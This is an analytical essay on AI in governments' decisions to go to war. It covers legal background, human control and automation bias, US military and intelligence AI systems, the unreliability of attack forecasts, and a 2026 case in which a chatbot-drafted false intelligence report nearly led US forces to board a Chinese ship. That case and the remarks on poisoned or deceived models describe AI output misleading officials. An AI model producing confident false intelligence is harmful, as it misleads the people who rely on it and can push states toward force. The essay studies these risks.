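# Artificial intelligence in state decisions to go to war, and the loss of human control

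## What is a decision to resort to force, and what does it mean to control it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose label for computer systems that recognise patterns, make forecasts, write text or recommend actions. Governments use it to watch for threats and to estimate what rival states will do next, and its output can influence a decision to go to war. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), the international relations scholars Erskine and Miller described that influence as "limited and indirect" but expected it to become direct before long. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they still called this expectation speculative, though they also thought the change inevitable. They reason that AI has already spread through courts, hospitals and aviation, that states feel they must match their rivals, and that technology companies now seek defence customers. These trends make wider use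 likely, but they don't show much about how much weight leaders will give a machine's forecast.

A decision to resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force against another state or on its territory. The 2003 invasion of Iraq and Israel's strike on the al Kibar facility in Syria both followed such decisions. People can lose control of the decision in three ways. An automated system may act by itself. A machine's advice may determine a choice that people formally make. Or the state may depend so heavily on companies, allies and systems it does not command that outsiders can shape what it does.

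### Starting a war and fighting one

International law treats the start of a war and its conduct separately. *Jus ad bellum* governs whether a state may use force. *Jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, and it binds them all regardless of who started the war. *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives a practical reason for keeping the two apart: if protection for the victims of war depended on naming the aggressor, every side would claim to be the one attacked.

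Most debate about military AI concerns how wars are fought, above all autonomous weapons and the software that suggests targets. But a battlefield machine can also raise the question of who started the war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, the law professor Deeks (2018) discusses a hypothetical case from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot's software classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots are firing at people. Besides the question of whether the robots chose lawful targets, which is about how wars are fought, the case raises two questions about the resort to force: whether Estonia and Russia are now at war, and who decided that they should be.

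Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids a state to use or threaten force against another country's territorial integrity or political independence. There are two exceptions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, or to help defend another, if an armed attack occurs. The Security Council may also authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and has judged that measures short of force would not be enough. Authorisation takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. In nearly every war between states, therefore, at most one side can lawfully resort to force, according to an ICRC casebook.

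Self-defence is also limited by necessity (no peaceful option would do) and proportionality (no more force than is needed to defeat the attack), as Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) summarise in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*. States and scholars disagree about how early the right begins. Some follow a formula that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out in an 1842 letter to a British envoy, which limits early action to a need that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others would let a state act in the last feasible window before a specific, serious threat becomes an attack. The earlier a state may strike, the more its legal case depends on predictions, which AI developers offer to improve.

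### From first signal to first strike

If a hostile neighbour's armoured brigades leave their barracks, a government that responds with a strike goes through seven steps: collection of intelligence, warning, assessment of intent, options, legal advice, authorisation and execution. Real governments return to earlier steps and run several at once, but AI has a different job at each one.

Satellites photograph military brigades, and listening stations pick up their radio traffic. Intelligence agencies already use algorithms to interpret intercepted messages and identify people of interest. AI is most established at this level, several layers below the leadership. Warning is the judgement that the collected signs indicate danger. Deeks and colleagues report that the United Nations, the CIA and the US Defense Department have all tried to use public data to predict where conflict will break out.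 Such a system may give officials extra days, but it may also produce a false alarm.

Intent is much harder to establish than movement. The brigades may be about to invade, or the neighbour may be bluffing to win a concession, as states often do. A useful forecast would have to account for the neighbour's domestic politics, its economic interests and the psychology of its leaders. It would also have to draw on past cases, but states have recognised a relatively small number of armed attacks since 1945, in circumstances so different that one may be no guide to the next. Designers may also build their own faulty preconceptions about the neighbour into the software. Live cyber attacks are easier to detect because they leave unusual patterns of traffic that a program can match. A system's success at spotting intrusions therefore gives its operators no particular reason to trust its predictions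 of a foreign president's plans.

When the prime minister's staff draw up options, software can simulate many possible attacks and responses and estimate the probability of each outcome. It can also help them compare three losses: the damage if the country waits and the attack comes, the damage it would inflict by striking when no attack was coming, and the damage the neighbour would do in return. Health officials routinely make such comparisons. Deeks and colleagues doubted that leaders contemplating war weigh losses this carefully, which is probably the best argument for using AI.

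Legal advisers then ask whether force is necessary and how much would be proportionate. To automate any part of that advice, programmers must turn contested concepts into yes-or-no branches of code. A state that reads the Charter permissively will also train its system on different historical examples than a cautious state would, so the software will tend to reproduce the state's existing reading of the law.

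Authorisation is the formal decision to use force, made by a leader, a cabinet or a legislature. Deeks and colleagues regarded the idea of a computer making that final decision for a nation as science fiction, at least for now. They made an exception for fast-moving settings such as cyber defence, where a system might respond at the execution stage before anyone had considered whether it should. An adversary can also use AI at the execution stage, for instance by forging a video in which a commander orders an attack or a retreat.

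Mistakes can also pass down the chain. If a slightly biased warning feeds into a model of intent, and that model feeds into a ranking of options, the error may grow at each stage. The prime minister who sees the ranking still makes the final choice, but the early error has already narrowed her options.

### Two routes for AI

Deeks and colleagues distinguish algorithms that inform a decision from algorithms that make one. Erskine and Miller make much the same distinction and describe two ways AI could influence a decision to resort to force.

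In automated self-defence, officials authorise a system in advance to detect an attack and respond with force or a cyber operation, without a fresh human decision. Authorisation therefore comes before a crisis exists, rather than at the end of the sequence. The programmers of a cyber system would have to decide beforehand how it should distinguish an armed attack from a lesser intrusion, which response fits each kind of intrusion, and how to keep every response necessary and proportionate. When Deeks and colleagues wrote, most cyber defences they knew of only put up barriers or disconnected themselves from the network.

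The other route is through decision-support systems, which give people information, forecasts or recommendations but do not carry out the action. AI can contribute to every step, up to and including legal advice, while a person still makes the final decision. But if a support system recommends a strike and leaves ninety seconds to respond, the person can do little except agree, and the result may be almost the same as automation. Both routes can involve dependence on outsiders, since a foreign company may supply either the automated defence or the forecasting tool.

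### Why the reasons can be hard to find

Older AI systems apply rules that people wrote, so an expert can usually trace how one reached its answer. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many past examples, and it adjusts itself until it can link inputs to outcomes. These links are correlations and may not be causal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine learning systems are typically more opaque and less predictable than rule-based ones, although many current systems combine the two.

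Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. In a neural network, a common design, the program learns how much weight to give each piece of data. Its makers know in general terms what data went in, but they may be unable to tell whether a warning of attack rests mainly on troop movements, a human source, social media chatter or some factor that nobody had thought of. Governments have always hidden their reasons for going to war, but a government that relies on an opaque system may not fully know those reasons itself.

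A leader who is warned that the chance of attack is 90 per cent learns almost nothing about the basis for that figure. Designers can try to remedy this in part by making the system list its main grounds, such as satellite images of troop movements, stockpiles of weapons and the neighbour's past behaviour. Officials can then check the list and notice what is missing. If the system uses very large quantities of data, though, even the list may be too tangled for anyone to follow.

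Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and some analysts' tools, are a form of machine learning trained on text to produce likely continuations. Erskine and Miller conclude that such models always make things up, and that the result sometimes matches reality. That is a fair warning against reading a fluent paragraph as a considered judgement. But it describes how the models produce text, and only testing can show how often that text is right.

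### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe the role people play in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running. A person on the loop can supervise cyber defences and unmanned vehicles, but states buy these systems because they respond at once, and pausing each response to think about it removes most of that advantage.

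For nuclear weapons, governments have committed to the strictest form of human control, or something close to it. The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States promised human control in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions.

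These pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they leave open how much the approving person knows and whether that person can refuse in practice. A leader is in the loop whether she glances at a one-line forecast before signing or questions her analysts for three days. An official may fear that overruling the computer would be a catastrophic mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook evidence against it, also makes refusal less likely. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will end up merely endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor check.

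Erskine and Miller also ask whether there will be a single loop. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own tools and send up its own forecast. They expect this to make deference and opacity worse. It could also help, because a president who sees two conflicting forecasts learns that the matter is unsettled, which a single merged forecast would hide.

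The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where its proponents used it to call for more than a person's presence. They mention the person's role, the information available and how effectively the person controls the system. Deeks and colleagues found the idea alluring but vague, because each of these elements can be interpreted in different ways.

### Four conditions of control

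No agreed test says when people control a decision to use force. The one proposed here is a yardstick and has no legal standing. It has four conditions:

- Authority to decide: the people whom the constitution makes responsible take the decision, and they can refuse or change course.
- Understanding of the grounds: they know what evidence supports the case for force, how reliable it is and what is missing. They need not follow every calculation inside a neural network.
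- Time to consider: they can question the advice, hear objections and, where possible, contact the other side before acting.
- Independence: no company, ally or other outsider can block the choice or steer it.

The prime minister has undisputed constitutional power to order a strike, but she can be the human in the loop and still lack something she needs to control the decision. Her briefing might put the chance of invasion at 90 per cent when no one in the room can explain the number. She could then sign or decline, but she would have no grounds of her own for doing either. The explanation might instead be excellent but reach her four minutes before the deadline for a reply, when she would need an hour to understand it. Or she might have both the explanation and the hour, but rely on a forecast from a foreign firm that can alter or withdraw its model, and on satellite images selected by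 an ally.

No leader has ever met these conditions in full. Before AI, prime ministers already relied on spies they had never met and on allies with interests of their own. The conditions therefore work best as a way to compare an AI system with the arrangement it replaces, by judging whether it leaves the leader better or worse placed on each one. Earlier warning can add time, and a system that lists the grounds for its conclusions may provide a better explanation than an analyst under pressure. A system can also have mixed effects, such as giving the leader more time but less understanding.

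Chin and colleagues complain that writers on AI warn of losing control without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable but achieving them is not a foregone conclusion. To do this, a person or institution needs a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, determines whether to heat it, turns on the heating if needed and measures again. Chin and colleagues add three requirements: the ability to set and reset goals, enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the surroundings, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

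Much of this carries over. Authority corresponds to setting and resetting goals, including choosing to abandon a war the state has begun to prepare for. Understanding corresponds to sensing and to their requirement that the decision-maker have a good model of the surroundings. Time is a form of capacity, since a cabinet that needs a day to meet cannot control an exchange that lasts seconds, just as a thermostat that takes one reading a year cannot keep a room warm. Independence depends partly on the fit between goals, since a supplier with its own aims resembles the delivery driver in one of their examples who steals the parcels.

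The two accounts differ on whether control depends on results. A state whose automated defences reliably stopped attacks and never caused a war could count as in control for Chin and colleagues, even if no official had weighed any single response. Under the four conditions, that state would have given up control of those decisions, however well they turned out. A state can also meet the four conditions and still lose control of the results. Chin and colleagues imagine an AI system that monitors a border with an untrusted neighbour and makes too many errors to be reliable. The government feels that it has lost control of the border and sends in battle-ready troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbour takes the troops for an act of aggression, and the two states slide towards a war that neither wanted. Nothing in the example suggests that the government lacked authority, information,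 time or independence when it sent the troops, so it controlled that decision even though it lost control of what followed.

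## Which AI systems feed these decisions, and how far can their warnings be trusted?

The failed border monitor described by Chin and colleagues is hypothetical, but governments already own systems that could do parts of its job. Public evidence about these systems comes in three grades. A use is confirmed if the government concerned acknowledges it, reported if journalists or researchers describe it, and a vendor's claim if only the seller vouches for it. Confirmed use does not show that a program works, and even a program that works very well may not affect whether a war begins.

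### What the United States uses

The United States discloses far more than other countries. In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum is known as the AI Acceleration Strategy, and "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.

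Three of its seven flagship projects relate to decisions that come before a war. Agent Network is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up military simulations. Project Grant would change deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack, from what Hegseth calls static postures and speculation to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Of the seven projects, it is the most closely related to whether a war starts, but its one-sentence public description leaves out what the software will do and which official will decide how much pressure to apply. Hegseth gave each project six months to produce a first demonstration. These plans are evidence of what he intends, but they don't show that any of the systems is in use.

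GenAI.mil, another of the seven, is a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that could handle controlled unclassified information, according to Joint Base San Antonio. ChatGPT and Grok followed, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

Counts of GenAI.mil's users differ, partly because they measure different things. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed a million unique users after two months. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the number at 1.5 million. DefenseScoop (2026) described these as personnel using the platform, whereas *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called them daily users. The daily figure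 is hard to believe, because the Department of War said that a little over 1.6 million people in total had used the portal in its first six months. By late September an official claimed more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Hegseth's memo puts the workforce at three million.

These numbers measure how widely the portal is used. DefenseScoop describes it as a way to reduce drudge work, and gives the hypothetical example of a sergeant at Fort Hood who uses it to streamline contracts. She has no influence on a decision to go to war. A staff officer who asks the same chatbot to summarise a neighbouring country's troop movements for a briefing may have some, but the figures count both simply as users.

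The Maven Smart System is much closer to combat. The data company Palantir builds it, and it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. Another algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons available, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. On the first day of the recent war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

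These uses all concern a war already under way, but Maven is acquiring functions that matter before one starts. Sean Batir, Maven's former technology chief at the Pentagon's mapping agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. CSIS also lists the Joint Staff, which supports the president's chief military adviser, among Maven's users. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants to add force readiness, supply chains, budgets, and modelling and simulation. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Iran war had exposed the need to plan with a 90-day picture of munitions. A president would want to know about munitions and readiness before starting a war. War may also look like a better option if the president's military staff can promise a thousand targets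 in a day.

CSIS also mentions reports that the Pentagon used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Seizing a president on his own territory was a resort to force, but the model's use in the operation is no evidence that it influenced the decision to order the operation. The Pentagon has since quarrelled with Anthropic, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it was about to finish replacing the company's models.

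### Machine-written intelligence

Leaders usually judge threats from their intelligence agencies' reports, so the language models those agencies use may affect decisions to go to war more than Maven does. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) described Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open sources and answers questions about them. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's technology chief, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend" who is capable of insight but is also a biased fibber.

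The CIA has since become bolder. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that it had produced its first intelligence report made without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the agency had tested 300 AI projects in a year, and that Ellis promised people would keep making the important decisions. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not afford to wait for a risk-free approach.

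These uses are confirmed, but none of them shows that a president has read a machine-written warning of war, or that the first automated report was any good. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong.

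### Allies and rivals

NATO has its own version of Maven. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reported that it became fully operational on 22 June 2026, accredited for classified networks and approved for use in missions as well as exercises. Stanley said the Pentagon was also advising its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a few NATO and Asian allies. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor.

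Israel's best-known systems recommended targets in Gaza, as Erskine and Miller note, so they were used to fight a war already under way. China and Russia disclose much less. Ellis warned that China had made significant technological gains, but he was speaking for a rival agency that wanted more AI of its own, and those gains do not show that Chinese leaders consult software about war. Even less is public about what Russian leaders use. The United States therefore looks like the heaviest user partly because it publishes the most.

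| System | Evidence | Bearing on the start of a war |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network, Ender's Foundry, Project Grant (US) | Official plans | Potentially direct, above all Project Grant |
| GenAI.mil (US) | Confirmed use | Indirect, through staff papers |
| Maven (US, NATO) | Confirmed use | Mainly fighting, with a growing part in planning |
| Claude in the Maduro operation (US) | Reported use | The operation was a resort to force; influence on the decision unknown |
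| Osiris and automated reports (US) | Confirmed use | Indirect, through intelligence assessments |
| Target recommendation in Gaza (Israel) | Reported use | Fighting only |
| Raven Sentry, for predicting Taliban attacks (US) | Reported test | Fighting only |
| Rhombus Power's forecast of the invasion of Ukraine | Vendor's claim | Direct, if a government relied on it |

### How a program predicts an attack

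Of these systems, only Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power's software are known for predicting attacks. Silicon Valley contractors worked with US special forces on Raven Sentry to anticipate Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

To build a tool of this general kind, designers first define what counts as an attack, then collect past cases along with many periods in which nothing happened. For each date, they gather information that was available beforehand, such as road traffic or social media posts. The program learns to score the days before attacks higher than quiet days, and the designers test it on dates they left out of the training data. Once in use, it converts the latest observations into a probability of attack. Somebody must also choose how high that probability has to be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

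This method suited Afghanistan because two decades of insurgency had given the tool many attacks to learn from, and commanders could soon compare each prediction with what happened. But success in predicting one insurgency's attacks would have been little reason to trust the tool's forecast that one state would invade another.

Rhombus Power, a Californian contractor, makes that larger claim. Bajak reports that it used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 per cent certainty, four months ahead, for a US government client. Anshu Roy, the company's chief executive, described the inputs, all open source, as more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, gathered over more than ten years from news, satellite images and the internet. Bajak does not name the client or cite any independent check of the forecast.

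Five thousand streams provide many observations, but they can't make up for the scarcity of past invasions. The 80 per cent figure measures how confident the forecast was, not how often the company's forecasts come true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the events she rates at 80 per cent will happen. To judge Rhombus, a client would need to see all of its forecasts, including any confident predictions of invasions that never came. It would also need to know what its own analysts had already concluded from the same Russian build-up. Rhombus says it also alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches, which happen often enough to test the accuracy of those alerts.

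### Why wars are harder to forecast than weather

An army planning an attack has good reason to hide its preparations. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former US defence intelligence officer quoted by Bajak, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different box. An adversary that knows which signs the software monitors can suppress them, or stage so many exercises that real preparations look routine. Software that relies on open sources is easier to deceive because the adversary can read the same news and plant some of it. US officials also worry that adversaries could poison the models.

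A leader may also still be bluffing or undecided four months before he orders an invasion, and better sensors won't reveal a decision he has not made.

The hardest problem is that acting on a warning can change what happens next. Suppose a prime minister is warned that an attack is likely and reinforces the border, and no attack follows. Either the alarm was false or the reinforcements deterred the neighbour, and her engineers can't observe what would have happened without them. If they record a false alarm, they will train the next version of the system to discount the same signs, which may have been real. Or the reinforcements might frighten the neighbour into an attack it had not planned. The engineers would then record a correct prediction, although the warning helped to cause the war. Israel faced a similar problem without AI in 1973. It put its forces on alert that spring, when war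 with Egypt seemed near, and no attack came. That October its military intelligence watched Egypt and Syria mass their troops and kept judging war unlikely almost until the attack began.

### What an alarm is worth

Even without deception or feedback, most alarms are false because preparations for an attack are rare. Suppose that a neighbour is preparing to attack in one week out of every 1,000, and that a warning system catches 95 per cent of those weeks but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other weeks. These numbers are invented, and they assume a more accurate system than any that exists.

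Over 100,000 weeks, 100 contain real preparations, and the system catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 weeks are quiet, but 2 per cent of them, or 1,998, set off an alarm anyway. Altogether the system raises 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are right. As a single calculation:

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

So an alarm is right about 4.5 per cent of the time, because there are so many quiet weeks that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. A salesman could truthfully call this system 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies 98 per cent of all weeks correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.9 per cent on the same measure.

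Different changes improve the figure by very different amounts:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The system catches every real preparation | 4.8% |
| False alarms in 0.2% of quiet weeks instead of 2% | 32% |
| Preparations are real in 1 week in 20, as in a grave crisis | 71% |
| A second, independent system of equal quality must also raise the alarm | 69% |

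Cutting false alarms would make the system's warnings much more reliable, while catching the last few attacks would hardly help. For half of its warnings to be correct, the system could raise a false alarm in only about one quiet week in 1,050. Officials can move closer to that rate by raising the threshold for a warning, but they will then miss more real preparations. Requiring two systems to agree would also reduce false alarms, but together they would catch about 90 of the 100 real cases, compared with 95 for one system alone. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the two systems being independent. If both use the same satellite images, one well-staged exercise will set off a false alarm in both.

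The crisis row shows why the same alarm deserves different treatment at different times. When troops are already massing and talks have collapsed, the chance of an attack is higher than one in a thousand, and a leader has better reason to take the alarm seriously. But she needs some evidence of the crisis besides the alarm, or she will be counting the same signs twice.

An alarm that is right 4.5 per cent of the time is still useful, because an attack is about 45 times likelier after an alarm than in an ordinary week. That would easily justify moving a satellite, waking an ambassador or telephoning the other capital. It falls far short of justifying a first strike, because in more than nineteen cases out of twenty the neighbour would not have been preparing an attack. In a week without an alarm, the chance of real preparations falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, but only if the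 neighbour hasn't learned how to avoid triggering the system.

Repeated false alarms can also make the people who receive them less likely to act on later warnings. In the example, an alarm sounds about once a year, but a real preparation occurs only about once in nineteen years. A minister who has sat through a dozen false alarms might ignore the next alarm.

### The case for using them anyway

Intelligence services have far more material than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that his staff spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. A program that only counted vehicles at a neighbouring state's barracks would free analysts to think about why the vehicles were there.

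Earlier warning also gives leaders more time, one of the four conditions of control. If Rhombus's forecast came four months ahead, as reported, it would have left time for diplomacy, evacuating civilians and carefully examining contrary evidence. A second opinion from software can also be a check on people who have stopped looking at the evidence. Brown says that analysts rely heavily on instinct, colleagues and institutional memory, which may be what misled Israel in 1973. In a 2019 operation against the Chinese fentanyl trade, Rhombus's software helped find twice as many suspect companies as people had found without it, according to Bajak. But unlike a list of companies, a prediction of war can't be checked until the war comes or fails to come.

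These benefits come mostly in collection and early warning, where a mistake wastes a few hours of an analyst's time. They shrink as the output gets closer to recommending the use of force. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director of analysis, expected war-gaming to be the technology's "killer app", but doubted that any president would accept a warning justified only by "the black box just told me so".

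Testing could narrow the gap if governments invested in it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, which summarises press accounts of an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. Hegseth's strategy requires measuring how quickly AI systems spread, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but sets no standard for how often warnings must be right. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

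He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. If a real preparation occurs only once in nineteen years, owners who replace a model every few months will almost certainly do so before one occurs. Engineers can test each new version on data from the months before past wars, but a language model's recent training text will include reports that Russia invaded Ukraine, so a correct warning about that war would be weak evidence that the model can predict others.

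## Have computer errors already brought states close to using force?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to write. The report was wrong, and officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is the clearest public example of a language model's mistake leading armed forces to prepare to act against another country's ship. Computer errors caused similar scares during the Cold War, which are better documented because governments have since released records and retired officers have talked.

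### The Chinese ship

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the Pacific special operations headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's story, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

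The second use may have mattered as much as the first, because a formatted report carries the authority of the agency that issues it, while anyone reading an answer in a chat window knows where it came from. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account that follows CNN's text closely, describes the report as the kind of document that military officials trust. Commanders trusted it, and armed personnel got ready to board and military aircraft took off before officials looked at the report more closely. They then discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

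All of this rests on four people whom CNN did not name, and they did not all vouch for every detail. Newsbomb's *Παραλίγο να ξεκινήσει πόλεμος ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account, keeps CNN's count of sources for the main claims:

| Claim | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two |
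| The report "almost started a war" | Probably one |

The last entry is uncertain because The Indian Express attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people. Most other accounts attribute both to the same person, including Newsbomb and the AFP news agency's summary in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* lists several details as still unknown, including the ship's name, the exact date, the real cargo and whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two may be small, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's report does not make clear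 exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Some retellings are more definite about how it was caught. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, and Perfil mentions inconsistencies in the original data. This detail matters because a routine review would mean that the military's safeguards worked, though very late, whereas a chance question from one officer would mean that they failed and the military was lucky.

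Nobody outside the government can compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest, so outsiders also cannot tell how much of the blame belongs to the chatbot, or whether a careful person would have made the same mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs crisis simulations at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources, which fits what is known of the case. One of CNN's sources said that such errors had occurred elsewhere in US intelligence since AI tools spread. Others said that younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools, and that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly.

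Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters answered CNN's questions. Within two days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, demanded an investigation (Report, *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне*, 2026). They wanted the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records. But their letter cited press reports and did not independently establish what had happened (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). On 29 October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations (Wilkinson, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026). The Pentagon is not known to have confirmed or denied CNN's account by then.

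### Did it almost start a war?

Boarding the ship would have been a borderline case of resorting to force. On the high seas, only the country whose flag a merchant ship flies normally has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a foreign warship to board without that country's consent in a few situations, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, but a suspected nuclear cargo is not one of them. However, the United States was at war with Iran, and the law of naval warfare lets a country at war search neutral merchant ships if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying war supplies to its enemy. CNN did not say where the ship was bound. The United States had an arguable right to search it if it was sailing to Iran, but a much weaker case if it was sailing anywhere else.

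Even an unlawful boarding does not always count as force against a state. After Canadian officers boarded a Spanish trawler outside Canada's waters in 1995, the International Court of Justice treated boarding with limited force as a normal part of enforcing fishing rules. A boarding by armed troops with air support, acting on a claim about nuclear weapons, would have been harder to describe as policing. If the troops had exchanged fire with the crew of a Chinese-flagged ship, or with a Chinese naval escort, China could reasonably have said that the United States had used force against it.

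A war would have required much more, above all a Chinese decision to fight back. The Maritime Executive's forecast was more cautious than that of CNN's source: it thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. Two earlier incidents support the more cautious forecast. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, but did not get one. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Crowds attacked US diplomatic buildings in China, but the Chinese government did not retaliate with force.

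But American troops did not board a Chinese ship by force in either crisis, and China's navy is far stronger today than it was in the 1990s, so a boarding in 2026 might have been more dangerous. The public evidence supports the claim that a chatbot's error nearly led to an armed boarding, with some unknown risk of a clash, which is a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. Chinese comment was also fairly calm, though the boarding never happened. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification.

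### Two American false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike on its way. The same picture appeared at other command posts, including the Pentagon's. The computers were working, but test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

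The computers combined reports from satellite and radar stations, but officers could also contact those stations directly. They doubted the warning because none of the stations had detected a missile. The alarm was over in about six minutes. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of it, he wrote to President Jimmy Carter about the tremendous danger of such errors. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, noted in a memorandum that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

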